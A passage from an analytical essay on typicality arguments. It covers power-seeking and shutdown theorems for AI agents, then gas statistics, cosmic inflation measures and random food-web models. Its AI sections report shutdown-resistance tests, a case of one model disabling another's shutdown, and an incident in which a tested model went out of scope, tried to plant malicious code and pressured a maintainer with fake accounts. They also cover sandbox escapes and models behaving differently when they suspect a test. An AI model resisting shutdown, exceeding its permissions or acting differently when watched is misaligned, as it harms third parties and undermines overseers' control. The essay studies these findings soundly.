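The proof also requires that the agent could not have entered the new region during training, a condition Krakovna and Kramar do not state. Suppose the agent trained in a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99, and a one-way door led to a region containing shutdown and three self-loop states. A goal that assigns 50 to shutdown and 0 to everything else beyond the door is compatible with staying in the room. If the 50 were assigned to one of the self-loop states instead, going through the door would yield about 4,900, so the agent would have gone. Of the four places the 50 could be, training therefore rules out the three that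 would make the agent avoid shutdown. This problem does not arise if designers put the agent in the new region themselves, as the CoinRun testers did with their new levels.

The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely is harder to defend. Under this assumption, training fixes the rewards of visited states, but the rewards of unvisited states can vary in every possible way. The compatible set therefore includes goals that reward coins in old levels and an arbitrary list of screens in new ones, and such goals vastly outnumber the natural ones. But the CoinRun agent behaved similarly in the old and new levels, and Krakovna and Kramar describe its possible goals in terms of coins and the ends of levels, which occur in both.

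A trained agent may still avoid shutdown more often than n/(n+1) suggests. Like the coffee-making agent, it gains nothing from being switched off, whether it has learned to pursue coins or the ends of levels.

### What reward does during training

Krakovna and Kramar don't assume that an agent learns the reward function its designers used. Turner came to think that this distinction between the training reward and what an agent learns undermined the earlier theory. In the May 2023 note calling the earlier essay irrelevant to alignment, Turner objected that reward functions are not goals, that real policies are not optimal, and that reward usually supplies gradients, the adjustments an algorithm makes to a network.

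In a typical training method, a neural network assigns a probability to each action. The algorithm runs the network many times, then adjusts the network's parameters to make actions more likely if they were followed by more reward than expected and less likely if they were followed by less. The reward determines the direction and size of each change, but the network may never represent the reward function, and after training there may be no reward at all.

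Rewards the agent never receives therefore cannot affect it. Turner and Tadepalli observe that if a player never leaves the first room, no reward outside that room can influence what it learns. Two reward functions that differ only outside the room are separate members of an orbit, but they lead to the same training, so a count over the orbit may count a single agent many times.

Turner's note describes the 2022 paper as more realistic on this point because it treats reward as an input to training. That description is accurate for the theorem, which makes no claim about the trained network's goals, but less accurate for the paper's prediction that advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the world. The prediction assumes that capable agents will pursue internal goals and that different rewards will give them different goals. Turner and Tadepalli label the prediction as speculation.

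### Shutdown tests with changed instructions

Researchers can also test what trained systems do when someone tries to switch them off. The agent is usually a language model that can run commands on a computer. The scenarios and instructions that the testers wrote, weighted by how often they ran each one, also form an ensemble.

Palisade Research reported a widely discussed test of this kind in 2025. As Thorstad describes the full study, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models maths problems, which the models requested one at a time. Partway through, a message said that the next request would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

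When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the models should comply even if this interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%.

Thorstad finds the initial result unsurprising because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that no significant harm was at stake and that most of the trouble under clear instructions came from one model out of thirteen.

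Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why models resisted. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs under each condition:

| Condition | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| A shutdown notice arrives during the task | 7% |
| The instructions also warn of the notice and ask for compliance | 84% |
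| The instructions give shutdown priority and explain how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes after the task | 100% |

The rates are not directly comparable with Palisade's because the DeepMind team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model looked around before complying, whereas Palisade counted only successful resistance. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini did not resist in any of 500 runs. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The team also warned that resistance could reappear in a modified test. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well in the DeepMind environment than the team's did.

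The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than an innate survival drive does. The last row of the table is good evidence for this, because an agent that valued its survival for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after finishing the task as before.

But Bostrom's thesis concerns survival as a means to something else, and an agent that wants only to finish its task has no use for survival afterwards. A commenter on the post made a similar objection, arguing that the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with the task but gave more weight to an explicit instruction when they had one. Such instructions can suppress one unwanted behaviour at a time, and the commenter doubted that anyone could list all the unwanted behaviours.

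In reply, one of the investigators distinguished two kinds of convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The investigator thought the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following were enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that the narrow kind, repeated over many tasks and situations, is all that instrumental convergence has ever meant.

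The commenter seems right about what the thesis means, but the investigator is right about the evidence, because a single maths task cannot show how wide the range of tasks is.

How often a model resists in a test also depends on how the test weights its scenarios. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that self-preserving sabotage nearly disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that businesses almost never use such language. If a model resisted in 90% of cases with goal-stressing prompts and in 0.1% of cases without them, a test that used both kinds equally often would give a rate of about 45%. If only one real prompt in 1,000 stressed the goal, the rate in actual use would be about 0.2%.

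A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported resistance to shutdown without any language stressing a goal, but its experiments concerned models protecting one another. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a history of good interactions with. The theorems about shutdown don't predict this, because switching off a second agent leaves the first agent's options intact unless the second was useful to it.

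### An incident and its replays

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the model's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

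With only 43 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and that range applies only to repeated runs of this task under these conditions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested four earlier models in different scenarios, as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research.

It was unclear at first whether Mythos 5 believed the people it targeted were real. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI's researchers as unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. AISI then replayed the situation in simulated copies of the original test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid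 grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

According to AISI (2026), telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is the most informative part of the replays because it changed only what the model had been told. If the model had attacked mainly because it believed the targets were simulated, contradicting that belief should have reduced the attacks, unless the model didn't believe the correction. Anthropic described a related problem in its review of several cybersecurity incidents, where Claude models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

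Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the decline in attacks.

In November 2026 Anthropic tested how often models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer system, used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour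 harder to predict.

### When a model suspects a test

In a test for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Let s be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, and let r₁ and r₂ be its rates of unwanted behaviour with and without suspicion. The measured rate is then

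r = s·r₁ + (1−s)·r₂.

Suppose the 96% also applied to the sandbox scenarios, where r was 3.1%. If the model misbehaved only when it did not suspect a test, r₂ would be 0.031/0.04, or about 78%. If it misbehaved only when it was suspicious, r₂ would be zero. The measured rate would be 3.1% in either case. r₂ matters most in deployment, where a model may have less reason to suspect a test, but a test that nearly always arouses suspicion hardly constrains r₂.

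More scenarios of the same kind would not help, because they would mostly make the estimate of r₁ more precise. The testers need scenarios that the model does not recognise, or records of how it behaves in ordinary use.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the measured rate of power-seeking in either direction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a policy with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, and would seek power more directly once it detected that training was over. Tests would then make such a model look safer than it is. But a model that thinks its surroundings are fictional may do things it would otherwise avoid, or treat an obstacle as part of a puzzle, and tests would then make it look more dangerous than it is.

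The DeepMind shutdown test shows signs of the second effect. Without an advance warning, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge in 33% of its failures, the runs where it did not comply at once. With a warning that included an instruction to comply, the figure was 89%. Failures without any such suspicion fell from about 62% of all runs to 2%, while failures with that suspicion fell only from 31% to 14%. This is only a correlation, and models do not always write down what drives their choices.

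Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating unwanted behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The replays support this advice, since the model often gave bad reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the test can't establish whether a model that suspects it is being tested would behave as well elsewhere.

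Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about a situation unlike anything in training. A test that a model recognises as a test may be familiar to it in the most important respect, because developers also test and correct models during training. The theorem's new situation would then correspond more closely to deployment, or to a test realistic enough to pass for deployment.

### Why the rates do not test the theorems

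The theorems about optimal policies follow from their premises, so an experiment can only show whether a real system meets those premises. These experiments show that current models do not meet them exactly. An optimal agent with fixed rewards and full knowledge of its environment makes the same choice on every run, unless two choices are tied. Gemini received the same instructions on every run but complied at once in only 84% of them.

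The two kinds of percentage also count different things, since the 10/11 for the grid is a share of reward functions in one environment and the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is a share of scenarios for one trained model. Even if three quarters of the reward functions in an orbit favour avoiding shutdown, a model whose goal corresponds to one member of that orbit might resist every time or never without contradicting the theorem. Testing thirteen models does not help much, because their developers trained them in broadly similar ways and did not draw their rewards from an orbit.

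A tendency across inputs also does not imply that a model will disobey. For example, an assistant that always follows orders might be able to make tea, make coffee or shut down. Two of the three orders keep it running, and swapping the order to shut down with either of the others makes it prepare a drink instead. It is therefore retargetable away from shutdown, with n = 2, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies to it, even though it shuts down whenever someone asks it to.

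The shutdown tests provide some evidence about the premise of retargetability, since a few sentences of instructions raised Gemini's compliance from 7% to 100%. But these instructions made shutdown more likely, and the theorem needs changes that make it less likely while staying within a specified set of inputs. Instructions in English also have no obvious set of permutations that could serve as that set.

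*Montezuma's Revenge* would be a better test. The four item values can be arranged in 24 ways, and a researcher could train several agents on each arrangement and count how many leave the first room. Repeating this with DQN, Go-Explore and newer algorithms would show whether better learners are easier to redirect. Including negative values would show how much of the tendency depends on the values' signs.

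## Typicality in physics: gases and the early universe

Since the nineteenth century, physicists have drawn conclusions about single systems from what holds in almost all possible cases. They can check those conclusions for gases in a laboratory. In 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann used a counting argument of this kind to explain why a gas released into one half of a box soon fills the box and never gathers in one half again. Cosmologists later applied the same mathematics to the universe and got answers that differ by a factor of about 10⁷⁸.

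### Counting particles in a box

The microstate of a gas in a box is the exact position and velocity of every particle. Its macrostate is what instruments can detect, such as its temperature and its density in each part of the box. A great many microstates share each macrostate.

For a simple count, one can ignore the velocities and record only which half of the box each particle is in. Four particles have 16 possible arrangements. Six of these put two particles on each side, eight put three on one side and one on the other, and two put all four on the same side. With more particles, nearly even splits take over:

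| Particles | Arrangements with 40% to 60% on the left | Arrangements with all on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 100 | 96% | about 8 in 10³¹ |
| 1,000 | all but about 2 in 10 billion | about 1 in 10³⁰¹ |

An even spread is the equilibrium macrostate, in which the gas no longer changes visibly. Boltzmann defined the entropy of a macrostate M as

S(M) = k log μ(M),

where k is a constant and μ(M) is the volume of the set of microstates that belong to M. Equilibrium has the highest entropy because it has by far the largest volume. In the language of Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the Approach to Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, a property is typical in a set if, by a given measure, all but a tiny fraction of the members have it. Equilibrium is typical among the microstates with a given energy.

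### Why this measure?

Positions and momenta vary continuously, so physicists compare sets of microstates by volume instead of by counting them. Their standard choice, the Liouville measure, gives equal weight to equal volumes in the space of positions and momenta. As the particles move, a set of microstates may change shape, but the laws of motion keep its volume the same. Sheldon Goldstein, a mathematical physicist who defends Boltzmann's approach, holds in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* that a measure of typicality must be "natural and not contrived", and that what counts as typical should not change with time.

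Conservation alone does not determine which measure to use. Imagine particles that bounce up and down forever in the left half of the box without meeting. A measure that puts all its weight on this repeating motion is also conserved, and by that measure the gas typically stays on the left. Goldstein's colleague Nino Zanghì points out that only the Liouville measure is conserved whatever the forces between the particles. But any actual system has just one set of forces, so Frigg (*Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium*, 2010) doubts that this fact is relevant. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) identifies only one earlier paper that tried to justify the choice of measure.

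Successful predictions give the measure better support. In *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, Schiffrin and Wald (2012) argue that it works because of how gases evolve, and deny that physicists use it because they know nothing about the microstate, since "nothing can be derived from ignorance". If a gas passes through its possible microstates thoroughly enough, the share of time it spends in any region is proportional to that region's volume. Passing through all of them would take far longer than anyone could wait, but collisions and diffusion erase traces of the starting arrangement much sooner.

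Because the majority is so large, the choice of measure also matters less. With 1,000 particles, the uneven arrangements in the table would have to be about five billion times as probable, on average, as the others for the two groups to be equally likely. On the eleven-state grid, the arrangements that favour shutdown would have to be only ten times as probable as the rest. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) also ties typicality to large numbers of degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which a system's parts can vary.

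### Counting without dynamics

The count shows that equilibrium takes up nearly all the possible microstates, but not that a gas outside equilibrium will get there. Frigg considers a law of motion under which nothing ever moves. The volumes are the same, but a gas that starts on the left stays on the left. Oscillators that do not affect one another also fail to reach equilibrium. The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink gives a more abstract example. The points along a single path through the space of microstates have zero total volume, so points off the path are typical, yet a system that starts on the path never leaves it.

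Goldstein and the physicist Joel Lebowitz also claimed that nearly all microstates in each macrostate lead to higher entropy. Frigg answers that this, too, depends on the dynamics and does not follow from the sizes of the macrostates. The claim also raises a problem about the past, because the laws of motion work equally well backwards. If nearly all microstates of a half-spread gas lead to higher entropy, nearly all of them also came from higher entropy. To recover the actual history, we must also assume that the gas began in a low-entropy state.

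Goldstein and Zanghì told Frigg that they had never meant to leave out the dynamics. Goldstein had written that the dynamics would have to be "ridiculously special" to keep a gas away from equilibrium for long. On this reading, the argument includes the claim that both the forces and the starting microstate are typical.

The first claim requires a way to say which forces are typical. Frigg found no natural measure over all possible laws of force, so he used a topological notion of smallness. By that standard, systems with completely regular, solvable motion are rare, which helps the argument. Unfortunately, ergodic systems, which spend time in every region of their state space in proportion to its volume, are rare too. In 2009 Frigg could complete the argument only by assuming three unproved conjectures about chaotic motion. In *Demystifying typicality*, Frigg and Werndl (2012) argued that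 typical gases are ergodic on all but a small part of their state space, and that typical starting conditions therefore lead to equilibrium.

Other defenders think the criticism rests on a misunderstanding. Lazarovici and Reichert (2014), in *Typicality, Irreversibility and the Status of Macroscopic Laws*, see typicality and Boltzmann's H-theorem, which describes how collisions drive a gas towards equilibrium, as parts of one explanation rather than alternatives. Werndl and Frigg (2015), in *Rethinking Boltzmannian Equilibrium*, reverse the usual order by defining equilibrium as the macrostate in which a system spends most of its time and then proving that this macrostate is the largest.

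A toy model named after the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest shows how much a simple rule of motion adds. N numbered balls lie in two urns, and at each step someone draws a number at random and moves that ball to the other urn. If the left urn starts with more than half the balls, its expected excess after t steps is

(1 − 2/N)ᵗ × (the initial excess).

If a million balls all start in the left urn, its excess over half falls from 500,000 to about 9,200 after two million steps, with random variation of only a few hundred balls. *Irreversibility and typicality* (2019) proves for this model that a single run typically behaves like the average when there are many balls. If the rule moved no balls, the number of possible arrangements would be the same, but the urns would never even out.

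Frigg is therefore right that the count alone is not enough, but the defenders are right that the further assumption needed can be modest, because many different motions will carry a gas into a region that large.

### How probable is inflation?

Cosmic inflation is a hypothetical burst of very fast expansion in the early universe. It would explain why the universe looks so uniform and why space is so nearly flat. Cosmologists measure it in e-folds, each of which multiplies distances by e, or about 2.72. Realistic models need about 60 e-folds, which multiply distances by about 10²⁶. If inflation required extraordinarily rare starting conditions, those conditions would need an explanation too.

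General relativity has the same mathematical form as the mechanics of particles, so it also has a Liouville measure. Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart derived it in 1987 for simplified universes that are the same everywhere. Such a universe has a size, an expansion rate H and a single field φ whose energy can drive inflation. Hawking and Don Page then found that the total measure is infinite, because there is no upper limit on size. Typically, the universes that inflate and those that do not both have infinite measure, so dividing one measure by the other does not give a probability of inflation.

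The infinity comes from universes so large that nobody could detect the curvature of their space. To remove it, Gibbons and Turok (2008) proposed in *The Measure Problem in Cosmology* to treat all universes with curvature below some limit of detection as the same. They applied the measure near the end of inflation and found that the probability of N e-folds was roughly e^(−3N). For 60 e-folds, this is e^(−180), or about 10⁻⁷⁸.

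They derived the exponent by running universes backwards in time. Let δH be the small difference between a universe's expansion rate and that of an ideal inflating solution. Going backwards, it obeys

dδH/dN = 3δH,

so it grows by a factor of e³, about 20, with every e-fold. A universe can have inflated for 60 e-folds only if the difference was still almost unimaginably small at the end, and very few universes meet that condition.

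Sean Carroll and Heywood Tam reached the opposite result in *Unitary Evolution and Cosmological Fine-Tuning* (2010) with the same measure, applied early. Schiffrin and Wald reproduce their figure with the approximation

P(N) ≈ 1 − (4/π)·√(2m²N/(3H²)),

where m is the mass of the field and H is the expansion rate at the moment when one applies the measure. With Carroll and Tam's values, m = 3 × 10⁻⁶ and H = 1/√3 in the natural units of gravity, the probability of at least 60 e-folds is 0.99996.

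Abhay Ashtekar and David Sloan also found a probability of inflation close to one. They worked in loop quantum cosmology, a theory in which the universe bounces at a maximum density and has no initial singularity. Corichi and Karami (2010), in *Measure problem in slow roll inflation and loop quantum cosmology*, shrank the parameter that controls the quantum effects to test whether quantum gravity explained the high probability. The probability rose towards one instead of falling towards Gibbons and Turok's value, because a smaller parameter puts the bounce at a higher density, where even more of the possible starting values lead to inflation.

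### One measure at two moments

Corichi and Karami trace the disagreement to when each calculation assumes a uniform distribution. Ashtekar and Sloan spread universes evenly over the values of φ at the bounce, and most of those universes inflate. By the end of inflation, the dynamics has "funneled" them into a very narrow range of φ. Gibbons and Turok spread universes evenly at that later moment, so the narrow range gets almost no weight. If they had carried the early distribution forward, they would have agreed with Ashtekar and Sloan.

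But the laws of motion conserve the Liouville measure, so the choice of moment should not matter. As the range of φ shrinks, the range of sizes grows enough to keep the total the same. The discrepancy comes from leaving out universes above a certain size to make the infinite total finite.

Suppose that nine universes in ten inflate, whatever their initial volume, and that inflation multiplies a universe's volume by 1,000 while the others stay the same size. Each group of universes is weighted in proportion to the range of initial volumes it covers. If we set a maximum volume before inflation, 90% of the universes included inflate. If we set the same maximum after inflation, a universe that inflated is included only if it started at less than a thousandth of that volume. The ratio of inflating to non-inflating universes is then 9 to 1,000 instead of 9 to 1, so only about 0.9% of the universes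 included inflated. The shares differ because the two limits include different universes, while the weight of each universe stays the same. In the cosmological model, N e-folds of inflation multiply volume by e^(3N), which gives the factor e^(−3N).

Schiffrin and Wald compare this to asking what share of the whole numbers is even. If the numbers are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the share approaches one half. If they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, it approaches one third. The usual order may seem more natural, but preferring it is an extra assumption that does not follow from counting the numbers.

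Gibbons and Turok defend their choice of a late moment by pointing out that their result hardly depends on the exact limit of detection, while a result calculated early depends on it strongly. They also see no reason to decide which universes are indistinguishable at the very beginning instead of today. Corichi and Karami reply that the theory itself singles out the bounce, though they admit that ordinary general relativity has no such moment. *Comments on the Canonical Measure in Cosmology* (2012) shows that another choice gives a probability that depends on the cutoff but is not exponentially small.

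Making the model more realistic moves the two probabilities further apart. Real universes have ripples in their density and in space itself. When Schiffrin and Wald included small ripples, the early probability moved even closer to one, while the late probability fell to about e^(−(3+7k)N). Here k is the number of density ripples in the model, and each comes with two gravitational-wave ripples. Even k = 1 lowers the late probability from e^(−180) to e^(−600), or about 10⁻²⁶¹. Because the probabilities depend so strongly on the modeller's choices, we can't use them to tell whether inflation was likely.

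### A measure and a draw

A typicality argument needs a measure justified independently of the desired conclusion, and a reason to treat the actual system as a draw from that measure. A laboratory gas meets both requirements. Its dynamics conserve the measure, which has a long record of correct predictions, and someone who opens a partition cannot select the rare microstates that would keep the gas on one side.

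Schiffrin and Wald find no such reason for the universe as a whole. Its largest structures have not had time to lose the effects of their initial conditions, and because its size has no limit, it could never pass through all its possible states. They argue that the measure can then be justified only by postulating a "blindfolded creator" who threw a dart at a board of initial conditions, with the measure determining the area of each part. *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology* (2015) also concludes that the measure has no known physical justification in cosmology. The counting measure on an orbit also lacks a known physical justification, since no known process shuffles an agent's rewards.

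Gibbons and Turok concede much of this. They have no argument that their measure is unique "or even physically relevant", and they use it as a benchmark for how much a theory of the universe's beginning has to explain. This use is easier to defend, because a benchmark need not describe how universes arise. But the benchmark still depends on when one applies the cutoff.

Later proposals have made more progress on the infinite total measure than on justifying a random draw from it. *Entropy and the Typicality of Universes* (2015) constructs a finite measure, but acknowledges that using the Liouville measure still needs a good motivation and that nobody knows how probable any particular solution is. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) argues that the Liouville measure counts physically indistinguishable universes more than once. It finds families of possible replacements, but no obvious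 unique choice. *Non-minimally coupled loop quantum inflation with inverse-volume corrections* (2026) still calculates the probability of inflation from the Liouville measure, merging nearly flat universes as Gibbons and Turok did, and notes that other measures can give different probabilities.

Schiffrin and Wald explain why we cannot judge how likely inflation was by taking the universes that match what astronomers know about ours today and asking what share of them once inflated. Their example is a cup of water that contains a small ice cube at noon. Nearly all the microstates that fit this description lead to less ice a minute later, which is correct. Because the laws of motion are reversible, nearly all of them also imply that there was less ice a minute earlier, which is wrong if the cup stood undisturbed. Similarly, most universes that look like ours today would have had an extremely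 uneven past and no inflation.

Schiffrin and Wald therefore recommend proposing a simple early state and checking what it predicts. Cosmologists did this for the lightest elements. They assumed a simple hot beginning, without having to say how probable it was, and calculated how much of each element it would produce. The results matched the amounts in the universe today.

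## Random models of food webs and the internet compared with data

Ecologists and network scientists can compare a random ensemble with many real systems, whereas cosmologists can observe only one universe. One of the longest-running comparisons began in 1972 with Robert May, a theoretical ecologist trained as a physicist. Ecologists then generally believed that ecosystems with more species and interactions were more stable, but May showed that the opposite is true of randomly assembled ecosystems.

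### May's criterion

Imagine a community of S species at equilibrium, and let xᵢ be a small deviation in the abundance of species i. Near the equilibrium, the deviations follow

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

The first term represents each species' tendency to return to its usual abundance on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i. In May's ensemble, each Mᵢⱼ is nonzero with probability C, the connectance. The nonzero effects are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the interaction strength.

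About SC other species affect any given species. If their deviations all have size 1, their effects partly cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of σ√(SC). The self-damping term has size 1, so we would expect instability once σ√(SC) exceeds 1.

Random matrix theory makes this argument exact for large S. Any deviation is a combination of patterns that grow or shrink as e^(λt), where the numbers λ are the eigenvalues of the system. According to *Glassy features and complex dynamics in ecological systems* (2022), these lie within a circle of radius σ√(SC) in the complex plane. Self-damping puts the centre of the circle at −1. The community returns to equilibrium only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, so the condition is

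σ√(SC) < 1.

With C = 0.2, the upper limit on σ is 0.224 for a community of 100 species and 0.112 for one of 400. This is a typicality result, like the claim about gas in a box. When S is large, nearly all random communities below the limit are stable and nearly all those above it are unstable.

Allesina and Tang (2011) point out in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* that the ensemble also contains a particular mixture of interactions. With C = 0.2, 36% of all pairs of species interact, but in eight ninths of those pairs only one species affects the other. Only one interacting pair in 18 resembles a predator and its prey, with one species gaining and the other losing. Hardly any real food web would look like this, because feeding normally affects both species.

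### Predators and prey

An example with two species shows why the signs matter. Suppose each has an effect of size 2 on the other. If both effects are positive, a rise in one species raises the other, which raises the first again. The eigenvalues are 1 and −3, and the positive one makes deviations grow. If one species eats the other, a rise in the prey raises the predator, which brings the prey back down. The eigenvalues are −1 ± 2i, so the populations oscillate, but the oscillations die out however strong the interaction is.

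For a large community, let ρ be the correlation between the two effects within a pair. Allesina and Tang showed that the circle of eigenvalues becomes an ellipse, and the condition becomes

σ√(SC)·(1+ρ) < 1.

When every interacting pair consists of a predator and its prey, ρ is −2/π (about −0.64), and the limit on σ√(SC) rises from 1 to 2.75. With C = 0.2, σ can be as high as 0.615 for 100 species and 0.308 for 400. If the two effects in a pair always have the same sign, as in a mixture of mutualism and competition, the limit falls from 1 to 0.61. All three ensembles contain essentially the same interaction coefficients but arrange them differently.

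If every interaction is mutualistic, the effects no longer cancel on average, so the total effect on a species grows in proportion to S instead of the square root of S. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) includes this case in its table of criteria.

Allesina and Tang then made the predator–prey communities more realistic. In the cascade model, species are ranked and eat only those ranked below them. In the niche model, species are placed along a scale, and each eats those within one range of it. The table gives the largest community size at which at least half of 1,000 simulated matrices were stable, with C = 0.25 and σ = 0.2.

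| Type of community | Largest number of species |
|---|---|
| Mixture of mutualism and competition | 28 |
| May's random community | 72 |
| Predator–prey, niche model | 202 |
| Predator–prey, cascade model | 417 |
| Predator–prey, otherwise random | 482 |

Adding predator–prey pairs raised the limit nearly sevenfold, but then adding a realistic pattern of diets lowered it, by more than half in the niche model. So making an ensemble more realistic in one respect doesn't always bring its predictions closer to those of a fully realistic one. Allesina and Tang also warn that they gave all interactions the same average strength, whereas species that eat many things usually interact more weakly with each.

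### What measured food webs showed

Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, calculated the stability of 116 food webs from the sea, fresh water and land. They built a community matrix for each web from its Ecopath model, a type of fisheries model that combines data on diets, biomass, production and consumption. They had no measurements of self-damping, so they calculated how much each web would need to be stable. Under May's criterion, this amount should rise with σ√(SC), but they found no relationship.

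One possible explanation was that webs with many species and links have weaker interactions, since combinations that are too unstable would not last. Jacquet and colleagues found such a trade-off, but it was too weak to explain the result because σ was still higher than May's criterion predicts.

They then scrambled the matrices in several ways, keeping S, C and σ unchanged, to find out which features of real webs mattered. Every scramble removed the tendency for strong interactions to occur near the bottom of the web. The table shows the share of variation in stability that complexity explained after each further change.

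| Other feature removed | Variation explained by complexity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| The positions of strong and weak interactions | 0.6% |
| The correlation between the two effects in a pair | 20% |
| The large share of weak interactions | 64% |

The first two figures are not statistically significant. May's relationship thus reappeared when interaction strengths followed a normal distribution, as they do in his ensemble. Real webs instead have many very weak interactions and a few strong ones.

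This seems to conflict with Allesina and Tang, who found that a larger share of weak interactions makes predator–prey communities less stable. The size of the webs may explain the difference. Allesina and Tang's theory is about large matrices, while the measured webs had between 6 and 54 species or groups of species, and Jacquet and colleagues found that modules of only two to five species often determined a web's stability. A deviation can amplify itself only through a loop of interactions that returns to the species where it began. If a few strong interactions account for most of σ, a small web may have no loop of only strong ones.

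The data are also limited, because Ecopath assumes that each web is at equilibrium and its marine models describe commercial fish in detail but lump plankton and invertebrates together. Self-damping might also be stronger in more complex webs. Later research has not settled on a replacement for May's rule. *Evolution of foraging behaviour induces variable complexity-stability relationships in mutualist-exploiter-predator communities* (2025) describes negative, positive and absent relationships between connectance and stability. *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability* (2025) notes that empirical findings conflict on whether webs with more groups of organisms are more stable.

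May later recommended his criterion as a baseline for finding the non-random features that stabilise real systems. The scrambling tests use it this way, so it does not matter for them that no lake or reef resembles a draw from the ensemble.

### Bacteria that a random model did predict

In 2022 Jiliang Hu, Jeff Gore and colleagues at MIT tested a later theory of random ecosystems on communities of 2 to 48 species of bacteria. They varied the number of species, and they strengthened the interactions by adding food, which lets populations grow larger and change their surroundings more, for example by making them more acidic. MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?* reports that the communities went through three phases in the order the theory predicted. With few species and weak interactions, all species survived. As the number of species or the strength of their interactions increased,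 some species died out while the populations of the rest remained stable. Beyond a further threshold, the populations kept fluctuating.

The theory needed only the number of species and the statistics of their interactions. It probably succeeded partly because the experimenters assembled the communities themselves, much as in the theory. In a natural food web, species have arrived over a long time, and only some have survived. Jacquet and colleagues suggest that this history, in which later arrivals have increasingly broad diets, produces the many weak interactions that May's ensemble lacks.

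The theory also allows for extinction, whereas May's criterion determines only whether a community with a fixed list of species would return to equilibrium. In the theory, a community too complex to keep all its species can lose some and reach a stable state, or it can keep fluctuating. In the experiment, the fluctuating communities tended to keep a larger share of their species.

According to MIT News, the theory ignores whether interactions are predatory, competitive or cooperative. Allesina and Tang's results show that the type of interaction can matter a great deal, so a theory that worked for bacteria that mostly competed for food may not work for predators. Hu has since extended the work to invasions, and reported in a 2025 talk, *Emergent behaviors in complex microbial ecosystems*, that new species were less likely to establish themselves when the pool of species was larger and the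 interactions stronger.

### Attacks on hubs

Network scientists also drew a widely repeated conclusion about the internet from random networks. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds. In the first, every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, so most nodes have a similar number of links, or degree. In the second, the network grows one node at a time, and new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. This process, called preferential attachment, produces a scale-free network, in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many.

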